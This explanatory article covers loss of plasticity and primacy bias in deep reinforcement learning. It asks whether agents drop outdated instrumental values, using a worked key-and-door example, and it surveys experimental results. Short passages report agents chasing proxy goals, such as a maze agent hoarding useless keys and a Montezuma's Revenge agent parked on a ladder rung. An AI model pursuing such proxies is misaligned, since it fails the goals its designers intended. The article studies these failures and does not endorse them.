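# Loss of plasticity and primacy bias as obstacles to revaluing entrenched values

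## What it means to revalue a means to an end

Loss of plasticity is a decline, over the course of training, in a neural network's ability to learn from new data. Primacy bias is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Researchers have documented both in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent comes to value many things only as means to an end, and it may learn to do so early. Both problems raise the question of whether further training will remove the value the agent places on a means if the end later stops bringing reward.

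Philosophers have long distinguished two kinds of value. A thing has terminal value, which philosophers more often call intrinsic value, when it is valuable for its own sake (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*). It has instrumental value when its value comes from what it leads to, as with a train ticket or a course of antibiotics. Once the trip is off, the ticket is worth nothing to the traveller, and a sensible traveller sees this at once. Many artificial agents cannot revalue a means this quickly because of how they keep track of what things are worth.

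### Why agents store values

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the ends as numbers. The agent, which is the program that learns, observes its current state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that chess is an unusually clean case, because the reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing position and 0 for every other position. Players protect their queens, but this function gives no reward for having one, so a queen matters only because it helps to win games.

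The queen's contribution appears in the value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when two steps away. The part of a state's value that comes from its own reward is terminal, and the part that comes from later rewards is instrumental.

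An agent could work all this out afresh at every decision by using a model of its environment to search ahead through possible sequences of actions and add up the rewards. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, a 2005 study of how animals choose actions, Daw, Niv and Dayan explain that the tree of possible futures branches at every step, so a deep search takes a great deal of memory and time, and errors build up along the way. An alternative that takes less computation, which they call caching, is to store one number for the long-run worth of each action or situation and look it up when needed. But such a number is "divorced from the outcomes themselves". It does not record which reward it once predicted, so it does not change when that reward does.

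Daw and colleagues review experiments on rats that show the drawback of cached values. The experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then make the pellets less desirable by feeding the rats beforehand or pairing the pellets with illness. Moderately trained rats then press less. Extensively trained rats mostly keep pressing, as expected if they act on a cached value, although rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the change even after long training. The lever delivers no pellets during the test, so that the rats cannot learn anything new about what pellets are worth. Their persistence is therefore good evidence that they had stored a value, but not that they would have been slow to correct it.

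Artificial agents commonly fill in their stored numbers by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the agent compares its old estimate for the state it has just left, s, with a fresher one: the reward r it received plus the discounted stored value of the state it reached, s′. Then it moves the old estimate part of the way toward the fresh one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far each update moves a stored value toward its target. Since the update corrects one stored value using another, the effect of a changed reward spreads backward through the table one state at a time, from the end to the means.

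### A key, a door and a coin

Suppose an agent can take a key that opens a door, and opening the door earns a reward of 10. Taking the key earns nothing in itself. After enough training with a discount of 0.9, the agent has stored a value of 10 for opening the door and 9 for taking the key. If it can take either the key or a coin worth 3, it takes the key.

Now the door's reward drops to 0. An agent that searched ahead with a corrected model would value the key at 0.9 × 0 = 0 and take the coin straight away. The agent with stored values has to open the empty door and adjust its values. Suppose that on each visit it updates the key's value and then the door's, with a step size of 0.1. On the first visit, the key's value stays at 9 because the door's stored value is still 10 when the key's value is updated. The door's value then falls to 9. On the second visit, the key's value falls to 8.91.

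After n visits, the door's value is 10 × 0.9^n. Each visit moves the key's value a tenth of the way toward 0.9 times the door's value, so after n visits the key's value is 0.9^n × (9 + n).

| Visits since the change | Door's stored value | Key's stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 8.27 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 6.62 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 3.53 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 3.05 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 2.84 |

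The key's value falls below 3 at visit 23, and until then the agent keeps passing up the coin. The door's value fell below 3 at visit 12, so the means lags the end by eleven visits. With a step size of 0.01, the key's value after n visits is 0.99^n × (9 + n/11), and the switch takes 229 visits. Both learners follow the update rule exactly, and their values for the key would approach zero with more visits. A long delay is therefore not enough to show that a network resists revaluation, since a small step size produces one by itself.

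(The agent does not in fact get to zero. Once it prefers the coin it stops taking the key, and the key's value stays at 2.84. If the coin's worth later fell to 2, the agent would go back for a useless key.)

If the agent never returns to the key after the door's reward changes, perhaps because its training has ended or something blocks the path, then n stays at 0 and the key's value stays at 9, whatever the step size and however adaptable the learner. A stored value that is too low can keep the agent away by itself. Suppose the door had been empty from the start, so that the agent learned to take the coin, and someone then put a reward of 10 behind the door. An agent that always chose the highest stored value would never find out. But a value that is too high draws the agent back to where the contrary evidence is. So for a means that has lost its use, missing evidence is mainly a worry once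 training stops or when something keeps the agent away.

An outdated instrumental value can survive because the agent never receives evidence against it, which exploration or fresh data can fix, or because the agent receives the evidence but learns from it slowly or not at all. It makes sense to call the value entrenched only in the second case, meaning that it persists after the training data show that it no longer serves its end. Primacy bias and loss of plasticity are candidate explanations for this poor learning, but they cannot explain why an agent that never revisits the door still values the key.

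### From a table to a network

The agent in the example keeps its values in a table, where changing one entry does not affect the others. Deep reinforcement learning involves too many states for a table, so the agent stores its value estimates in the weights of a neural network called the critic. Many agents also have a second network, the actor, which chooses actions and is trained to favor those the critic rates highly. An outdated value can therefore persist in both networks. Even after the critic lowers its estimate of the key's value, the agent may keep fetching the key until the actor has adjusted too.

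In a network, the step size also does not reliably determine how fast a value changes. A step size of 0.1 always moves a table entry a tenth of the way to its target. A network's output depends on all its weights at once, so the same step size can move it a long way or hardly at all, and the count of 23 visits does not carry over.

Many agents learn from old experience as well as new by drawing training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of gradient updates per transition collected. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning agent that played Atari games, stored its latest million transitions and made one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. By 2025, ratios of 4 or more had become common among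 top-performing agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025).

An agent with a replay buffer can encounter a new reward and still train mostly on the old one. Suppose it has a DQN-sized buffer of one million steps, opens the door at a steady rate and samples the buffer evenly. 100,000 steps after the reward drops from 10 to 0, nine in ten of the stored door openings still show a reward of 10. A critic that fitted this mixture perfectly would value the door at 9 and the key at 8.1. The key's value would fall below 3 only after about 667,000 steps, when two thirds of the buffer had been replaced. This delay comes from the data, so even a perfectly plastic network would have it.

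### When a means looks like an end

Before the door's reward changes, the agent's behaviour doesn't show why it takes the key. A second agent might have a reward function that gives 9 for the key itself and nothing for the door. It would also store a value of 9 for the key and ignore the coin. The two agents' values for the key should differ only after the door's reward drops to 0, when the first agent's should fall to 0 and the second agent's should stay at 9.

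Keys and Chests, a maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a real example. Researchers rewarded an agent for each chest it opened, and opening a chest took a key. They trained it on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it even spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory.

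The training mazes could hardly have prevented this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal in a version of this game with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing the proxy still opens chests but gathers keys a little too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it takes long detours. Neither finding bears on entrenchment, because the 2021 agent was only tested on the key-rich mazes and not trained further on them. It therefore belongs with the cases in which no corrective evidence arrives.

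People can also mix up means and ends when they specify an agent's reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that thinks she enjoys vegetables would keep cooking them.

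Let r be the true reward function and V* the value function under the best policy. They define a proxy reward function r̂ as conflating means with ends if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals (1 − β)r + βV* for some β above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent is rewarded only for being in promising states.

The environment used to show the damage has three states. The agent starts in a common state, with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is to always try to move. It averages a reward of about 0.97 per step because the agent spends 98% of its time waiting in the common state. Measured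 relative to the common state, V* is about 97 at the instrumental goal, nearly as high as the 99 at the terminal goal.

Even slight conflation then leads to the worst possible average true reward. With β = 0.05, the proxy reward is about 3.9 per step at the instrumental goal but only about 1 per step for going around the full circuit. The agent therefore maximizes the proxy by staying at the instrumental goal forever, where its true reward is −1 per step. With these numbers, any β above roughly 0.02 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

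They also show how such a proxy can arise. A common method of reward learning asks people to choose between short stretches of behaviour and assumes that each choice reflects only the rewards within the stretch, but people also consider where a stretch is heading. If they compare single steps from the same starting state, and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the state it leads to, the method recovers the value function itself, shifted by a constant, so reward and value are fully conflated. Something similar seems to have happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

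The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and valuable but poorly rewarded states are easy to revisit. They concede that their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

Their result concerns the reward an agent receives, whereas entrenchment concerns the values it stores, which can be outdated even when its reward function is correct. If a programmer had added a reward of 4 for picking up the key, the key's stored value would settle at 4 once there was nothing behind the door. That is still above the coin's 3, so even an ideal learner would keep taking the key, however many more trips it made. Fixing that agent would require changing its reward function. But if an agent has the right rewards and still values the key at 9 after hundreds of updates from new trips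 to the empty door, the problem is in its learning.

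## Primacy bias: learning too much from early experience

People often give the first things they hear about a subject more weight than what comes later, which psychologists call the primacy effect. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a blog post from the Montreal research institute Mila, gives an example from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Some participants read that a man named Steve was smart, diligent, critical, impulsive and jealous. Others read the same words in the opposite order and thought less of him.

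In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) borrowed the name for a flaw they had found in deep reinforcement learning agents, which they defined as fitting the earliest experiences so closely that all later learning suffers. Their definition covers several possible causes. It also covers both agents that keep acting on their early lessons and agents that drop those lessons but still learn badly afterwards. Only the first kind could have an entrenched value.

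Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because agents collect their own training data. An agent that fits its first experiences too closely acts badly and gathers poor data, which makes recovery harder. A replay buffer also favors early experience. An agent that samples its buffer evenly is as likely to draw a new transition as an old one at any moment, but the old ones have been there longer and so have been drawn more often. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove that after N steps the agent has drawn transition number t roughly β ln(N/t) times, where β is the replay ratio times the number of transitions in each update. With their replay ratio of 10 and 256 transitions per update, an agent that has taken a million steps has trained on its 1,000th transition about 17,700 times, on its 500,000th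 about 1,800 times and on its 900,000th about 270 times.

This imbalance matters if the order of training affects a network in ways that later updates fail to undo. It would not matter for a lookup table that had already settled on the right averages for everything in the buffer.

### The priming test and the buffer test

Nikishin and colleagues tested whether early experience has a lasting effect on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm with an actor, a critic and a replay buffer. They used quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot must run. By default, the agent makes one update per step. In the experiment they call heavy priming, it collected 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then returned to ordinary training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

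They acknowledge that nobody would train an agent this way in practice. Their second experiment, on the same task, was less extreme. They trained a SAC agent with 9 updates per step, and it performed poorly. Then they trained a new agent with fresh random weights and the same 9 updates per step, but started it with the failed agent's replay buffer. Its returns (total reward per episode) climbed quickly and approached the best possible level.

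The failed agent therefore had enough good data to learn the task and had trained on it repeatedly, so this belongs with the cases where the learner makes poor use of the evidence it has. But the two agents differed in more than their weights, since the first made its early updates on a nearly empty buffer and the second had a large one from its first update. The experiment therefore shows that something had gone wrong in the first agent's networks, but not what.

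The bias does not strike everywhere. On cheetah-run, another simulated running task, SAC succeeded consistently even with 32 updates per step.

### The critic that missed its reward

One result in the same work is closer than the others to a failure of revaluation. In cartpole-swingup_sparse, an agent has to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. It earns reward only while the pole is up, so swinging the pole has only instrumental value. DrQ, an agent that learns from images, made no progress in one run. Nikishin and colleagues inspected its replay buffer by hand and found that about 2% of the stored trajectories reached the goal. The agent had found the reward many times, but its critic had learned nothing useful from it. When they periodically reset parts of the networks and kept the buffer, DrQ learned a near-optimal policy.

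They attribute the failure to the critic training on its own estimates. If nearly all rewards are 0 and all its estimates are near 0, nearly all its targets are near 0 too, so its estimates already match almost all of them.

In the key-and-door example, this is like an agent that learned early on that there was nothing behind the door, has since opened it several times and found a reward, and still puts no value on the key. The missing-evidence explanation does not apply, because the rewarded trajectories are in the buffer. The buffer also contains no conflicting rewards, because the reward function never changed. A critic that fitted the buffer perfectly would have valued the swing.

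The cartpole case still differs from clinging to an outdated means in two important ways. The cartpole critic's estimate was too low, whereas an agent that clings to a useless key has an estimate that is too high. The contrary evidence was also rarer for the critic, appearing in only one trajectory in fifty, while an agent that keeps fetching the key finds an empty door every time.

Nikishin and colleagues also report an estimate that stayed too high. On walker-stand, where a simulated two-legged robot has to stand up, DrQ's critic diverged to extreme values. They say such values don't return to a normal size even after hundreds of thousands of steps, and that they didn't cherry-pick these runs and both patterns are frequent. But the walker's inflated values were never right, since no reward had ever justified them. Neither run starts with a sound instrumental value whose end later stops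 producing reward.

### Runaway value estimates

The walker-stand run also helps explain the priming test. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found that primed agents do badly even on their training data, whereas an overfitted network normally does well on its training data and badly on everything else.

They repeated the test on finger-spin, a simpler task, with 1,000 random samples and 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. At 256 samples per update, the longest run used each sample about 25,600 times. The critic's estimates started out reasonable, then shot up, even for states and actions in the buffer. A network that had only memorized its early data would have got those values right.

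Their explanation starts with actions the agent has never tried. The critic's target includes its own estimate for whatever action the actor would choose next, and that action may appear nowhere in the buffer. If the estimate is too high, nothing in the data corrects it. The target rises, and the estimates for actions that are in the buffer rise with it. Two interventions support this account:

- When Hussing and colleagues penalized the actor during priming for straying from the actions in the buffer, the values grew much less, though they still grew.
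- When they replaced Adam, the standard optimizer, with plain gradient descent plus momentum, the runaway growth almost disappeared. With RMSProp, which keeps Adam's rescaling of updates by the size of past gradients but drops its momentum, the growth was even larger. They concluded that the rescaling was the problematic part. (They ran this comparison on networks with a smoother activation function, because with the usual one the actor itself became unstable.)

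Their primed agents could also recover. Learning started later with more priming, but it did start in many runs. In some runs, the inflated values first had to come down. In others, the values crashed from very high to very low and the network's internal features lost much of their variety, after which the agent sometimes stayed stuck. Hussing and colleagues suggest that this last outcome may be what Nikishin and colleagues saw in the agent that never recovered.

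A tabular example shows why an inflated value can take so long to fall. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads back to itself, with a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. Each update shrinks its stored value by only 0.1%, because the target is 99% of the same inflated value. Starting from a million, the value needs about 9,200 updates to fall below 100. The key's value in the earlier example fell much faster because it depended on the door's value, which depended only on a reward of 0.

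Hussing and colleagues then changed the critic so that it rescales its internal features to length 1 before the last layer, which stops the early layers from producing very large numbers. This kept the values from growing out of control during priming, and the agent began to learn as soon as priming ended. On a standard set of control tasks, agents with the modified critic and 8 updates per step matched the average performance of ordinary agents with resets and 32 updates per step.

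They also found runaway values in ordinary training on humanoid-run with 32 updates per step, where the values began to diverge at arbitrary points, not only at the start. They conjecture that the problem depends on how much of the state-action space the data covers. Early training would then be dangerous mainly because the buffer is small. This would also explain why the fresh agent in the buffer test did so well, since it never had to learn from a small buffer.

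Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, tested the role of untried actions more directly. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and held back 5% of its transitions from training. The critic's error was larger on the held-back transitions than on the training data, and larger still when they put the simulator back into those states and took the actions the current policy preferred. The critic's overestimates grew with the number of updates per step, and severe early ones took a long time to fade. They then replaced 5% of each training batch with transitions that a learned model of the environment predicted for the current policy's actions. Training with 8 updates per step became stable without resetting the networks.

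So the causes combine two problems, because the critic first makes errors where it has no evidence, and these errors then spread to states and actions where it has plenty.

Hussing and colleagues' work casts doubt on the claims that memorized early experience causes the damage and that the damage is permanent. Early training can still badly damage later learning, and a fresh network can still succeed with data that an old one fails on. They found that periodic resets still helped their modified agents at 32 updates per step. Resetting the actor recovered a meaningful part of the performance lost in going from 8 updates to 32, and resetting the critic as well recovered a little more. On one task, hopper-hop, they traced the remaining trouble to underestimation. SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates to guard against overestimation. A version with a single critic did better than full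 resets on that task, which suggests that this safeguard had made the agent too pessimistic.

A runaway estimate is a poor model of an outdated instrumental value. The key's stored value of 9 was modest and accurate, and the agent had learned it from real rewards. If primacy bias consists mainly of inflated estimates that reflect no real experience, then agents' slow recovery from it is weak evidence of how quickly an agent would give up an accurate estimate once the facts changed.

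Kang and colleagues still interpret primacy bias as overfitting to early experience. They trained SAC agents on two simulated movement tasks with a replay ratio of 10, reset one version seven times during training, and measured the critic's error across the whole buffer every 100,000 steps. Even with resets, the error on the newest data rose as training went on, and they concluded that resets alone do not cure primacy bias. Part of this rise could be lag, since the agent has trained on its newest data far less often than on the rest. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that the field has been moving away from early overfitting as an explanation and toward measurable changes inside the network, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that keep growing.

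In agents that plan ahead, primacy bias can also affect the learned model of the environment. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) distinguishes this bias, in which the model overfits what the agent saw under its early behaviour, from the bias in which the agent's value and policy networks overfit early data. Planning would bring the key's value to 0 at once only if the model had already learned about the empty door, and a model can be slow to learn that too.

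### Damage that outlasts the lesson

Two years before researchers named primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) showed a similar effect in image classification in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 2,500 passes through the data. In one version, every image started with a wrong label, and they corrected a fixed number of labels after each pass until all were right after pass 1,000. The network then trained on the correct data for the remaining 1,500 passes.

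By the end, the network had replaced the wrong labels it first learned for many of the training images, and its accuracy on those images was almost the same as if the labels had always been right. But its accuracy on new images was clearly lower and stayed lower. The same thing happened when the early data was merely a small part of the full set. Igl and colleagues attribute this to "legacy features", which are internal representations from early training that the network keeps using even though they suit the final data badly.

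So a network can correct what it learned first and still do worse for having learned it. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use a broader definition of primacy bias that covers this case. They say a network shows primacy bias if, after training on one task, it does worse on a new one than a randomly initialized network would, so the bias can be strong even if the network retains nothing of its first task. They use the term for harm to performance on new examples, and mostly reserve loss of plasticity for a network that becomes less able to reduce its error on the training data itself.

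Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, turned this kind of definition into a quantity. Take two networks with N parameters and the same training schedule, except that one spends its first phase on the target data and the other spends it on some other data. Let ℓ be the error on the target task and θ(t) a network's weights after t steps. Primacy sensitivity is the gap that remains in the long run:

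Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ℓ(θ_other-first(t)) − ℓ(θ_target-first(t))]

A positive Δ(N) means that the wrong start does lasting harm. In practice, the limit is approximated by training until performance on the target stops improving.

Their small-scale experiments use three sets of 28-by-28 images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). The other data consists of real images with fixed random labels, which a network can only memorize. The first phase lasts 30,000 updates and the second 120,000. In the second phase, three in four updates use correctly labelled images and the rest use a new randomly labelled set. The network never sees the original random set again.

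Small networks trained first on random labels ended up clearly less accurate on the real task than small networks that started on the real task. The gap shrank sharply as Harwani and Zheng widened the networks, and it almost vanished in the widest ones. The small networks had enough parameters to do the task well, since they did so when they started on it.

Harwani and Zheng also tested the networks on the original random labels again after the second phase. The small networks had learned these labels to high accuracy in the first phase, but their accuracy was much lower by the end. The networks no longer reproduced what they had learned first, yet that early learning still held back what they learned next. For entrenched values, this means that evidence of primacy bias is not by itself evidence that the early lesson persists. An agent could stop valuing the key and still be worse at learning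 what coins are worth because of its early training on keys.

To see where the damage might lie, Harwani and Zheng compared the units most active after the first phase with those most active after the second. Small networks reused many of the same units, and larger ones generally reused fewer. They suggest that a large network can learn new things using units that early training didn't rely on, while a small one has to repurpose the units it did rely on and does so badly. They looked at this only in simple networks, and they say it is still an open question why the units are hard to repurpose.

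They then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, they gave each model either English text or one of four other kinds of data: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, they gave all models three parts English to one part of the other data. At every size, the models that started on other data ended with higher error on English than those that started on English. The gap remained in the largest model, but they had also given larger models more data, so none had much spare capacity.

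The two models also differed in how much English training they got. At 1 billion parameters each half lasted 43,000 updates, so a model that started on English made about 75,000 English updates in total, and one that started on German made about 32,000. Harwani and Zheng say each phase was largely long enough for training to converge. But some of the gap could come from having had less English, and that part would be weak evidence that early data got in the way.

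Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the start. At each step, with a fixed probability, the program replaces the ordinary batch with one from a small sample of the later data. In the language models, the probability was 30% and the sample was 10% of the English corpus. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered the error on English in every combination they tried, and also the error on both kinds of data together. It raised the average number of English updates by half, to about 48,000, so the same caution applies. In smaller tests on text classification, models with less capacity needed more exposure, up to 20–30% of updates, to recover most of the lost performance.

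Exposure Therapy works only if the programmer knows in advance what the agent will face. For example, it could prepare an agent for a reward that will change on a known date, but not for one that changes without warning.

In most of these experiments, a quarter of the second phase still came from the early kind of data, which Harwani and Zheng included as a weak signal to preserve the early structure. When they removed it and trained 100-million-parameter models first on English and then only on another kind of data, Exposure Therapy made little difference to how well the models learned code or mathematics, although it still helped with German and Finnish. A replay buffer full of old rewards provides the same kind of continuing signal, so an agent that still trains on such a buffer may be worse off than one that trains only on fresh data.

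### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

For a language model, early experience means pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers often then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked whether pretraining limits what RLVR can teach.

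They could not control the pretraining data of a real language model, so they began with a small model of the process. They pretrained a network on MNIST, with the i-th most common digit appearing in proportion to i^−β. At β = 1.2, the setting for their main comparison, the most common digit makes up about 41% of the data and the rarest under 3%. Then they trained the network further with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, rewarding it for each correct answer. They compared this network with one trained from random weights using the same reinforcement learning.

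Coverage, the chance that a model gets an answer right at least once in k tries, was used to measure what the model can do at all. It shrank over training in the pretrained networks but not in the randomly initialized ones. Training on the rare digits raised coverage for a while, until the network began to forget the common ones. After more skewed pretraining, the networks learned the rare digits more slowly and fewer of their weights changed. They eventually reached perfect accuracy on the rare digits they trained on, so their early experience slowed the new learning but did not prevent it.

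Nguyen and colleagues explain this with an idea they take from Lyle and colleagues. A network can fit new data in two ways. It can reorganize its internal features, or it can leave them nearly unchanged and adjust how it combines them. Researchers call the second way lazy learning. A lazy network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

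This gives a test that works on real language models. Nguyen and colleagues computed this approximation for publicly released models, using the starting model and the change in weights, and compared its predictions with those of the fine-tuned model. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

| Fine-tuned model | Training method | Divergence from linear approximation | Share of weights unchanged |
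|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 17.95 | 69.5% |

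The divergence is tiny after reinforcement learning and at least about a hundred times larger after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The models' internal features also changed much less under reinforcement learning. The share of unchanged weights distinguishes the two methods less clearly, since it was higher in Klear-Reasoner than in two of the reinforcement learning models.

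These models differ in their data and training length, so the table cannot show that reinforcement learning is inherently lazy. Any method would leave a model near its starting point if the run were short or the updates small. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their own model for longer on hard problems, the linear approximation began to break down. Lyle and colleagues found that laziness can be reversible in small networks trained on modular addition. With a low learning rate, the networks memorized their training sums without learning to add. A large enough increase in the learning rate, even several hundred thousand steps later, made them reorganize their features and generalize.

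Staying close to the pretrained model doesn't necessarily prevent a model from revaluing a means either. A lazy model can change its outputs a lot if its existing features distinguish the cases that matter. A model that already represents the difference between a useful door and an empty one would need only a small adjustment to stop fetching the key. A model would have more trouble if that distinction had never mattered in pretraining, just as the skewed networks had trouble with digits they had seldom seen.

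Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems sorted by difficulty. It improved on the easy problems but barely on the hard ones, even when it trained only on those. Training on the full set lowered its coverage at 128 tries per problem on all three test sets, while training only on hard problems raised coverage slightly on two of the three. When they extended training on the hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more problems that had been out of its reach, but it forgot easier ones and its overall coverage fell. They ran each configuration only once, so differences of a point or so could be chance.

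The slow progress on hard problems may be due less to rigidity than to missing evidence. GRPO scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same problem, and Nguyen and colleagues used groups of 16. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 responses fail in about 85% of groups. Every response then scores the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. An outdated habit can persist for the same reason. If all 16 responses use a method that no longer earns reward, they all score 0 and the update doesn't change the habit. The model starts to unlearn it only when a response happens to use a different method and succeeds.

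## Loss of plasticity: when a network learns less from new data

Continued training can also make a network worse at learning, even when no particular early experience is responsible. Researchers test for primacy bias by changing the data a network sees first, and for loss of plasticity by giving the same network new things to learn at different points in its training. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that both arise because networks use up their capacity to learn. But a network can lose plasticity even when its early training helped it. In several of the experiments below, networks learn each new task better than the last for a while before they start to get worse.

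The decline takes two forms. A network has lost trainability if it can no longer reduce its error on the training data as well as a freshly initialized network could. It has lost generalizability if it still fits the training data but does worse on new examples than a fresh network would, like the network that Igl and colleagues trained on wrong labels and then on right ones. An agent needs trainability to learn that a door it keeps opening is now empty, because the empty door is in its training data. To apply that lesson to similar doors it hasn't tried since the reward disappeared, it also needs generalizability. An agent that had lost only generalizability might have to learn about each door separately.

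Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Forgetting could rid an agent of an outdated value, whereas loss of plasticity could make the agent slower to correct it. A network can have both problems at once.

### How researchers measure plasticity

One way to measure loss of plasticity is to train a network on a long series of tasks and record how well it learns each. This works only if the tasks are equally hard. Another way is to pause training at intervals, copy the network, train the copy on a held-out probe task and then discard it, which leaves the main training run unaffected.

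Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turn the second method into a formula. Let θ(t) be the network's weights at time t, and θ*(t) the weights after a fixed amount of training on a probe task with error ℓ. Plasticity is

P(θ(t)) = b − E[ℓ(θ*(t))]

where b is the error of a simple baseline and E is the average over many probe tasks. The change since the start of training is P(θ(t)) − P(θ(0)), which is negative if the network has lost plasticity. The baseline cancels out. For reinforcement learning agents, their probe tasks ask the network to fit random functions of the states in its replay buffer within 2,000 updates.

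Fitting a random function is meant to be a general test, while lowering the value of one key is a much more specific change. A network could do well on one and badly on the other. A fresh network is also a poor baseline for testing changes to stored values. A fresh critic's estimates start near 0, which is the right value for the key once the door is empty, so it would appear to have learned perfectly without learning anything. A fairer comparison would be with a network that had only recently learned to value the key at 9.

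Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure the share of a network's current error that k updates remove. A network that goes from an error of 2 to 1 and one that goes from 0.2 to 0.1 both score 50%, so the measure neither penalizes nor credits a network for starting with a small error. Studies that use different measures can therefore disagree about whether the same network has lost plasticity.

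### Long sequences of tasks

Psychologists saw signs of the problem in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) set out to demonstrate it with modern methods in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They made 2,000 tasks from 1,000 classes of photographs in the ImageNet collection. Each task was to tell apart two classes paired at random. A network learned the tasks one after another, making 250 passes through 1,200 training images for each, and was then tested on 200 others. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. None of the step sizes they tried prevented the decline. With the largest of the three they report in detail, the network did best on the first two tasks but later did worse than the linear network.

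They then used a problem that took less computation, so they could vary the conditions. Each of 800 tasks scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits in a new way, and the network saw each image once per task. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. It fell most in small networks, but it also fell somewhat in a network with 10,000 units in each layer. Accuracy fell whether the scrambling changed every 10,000 images or every million.

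In a second paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) separated the decline from forgetting. They taught an 18-layer network to recognize 100 classes of images, adding five classes at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because training continued on the old classes throughout.

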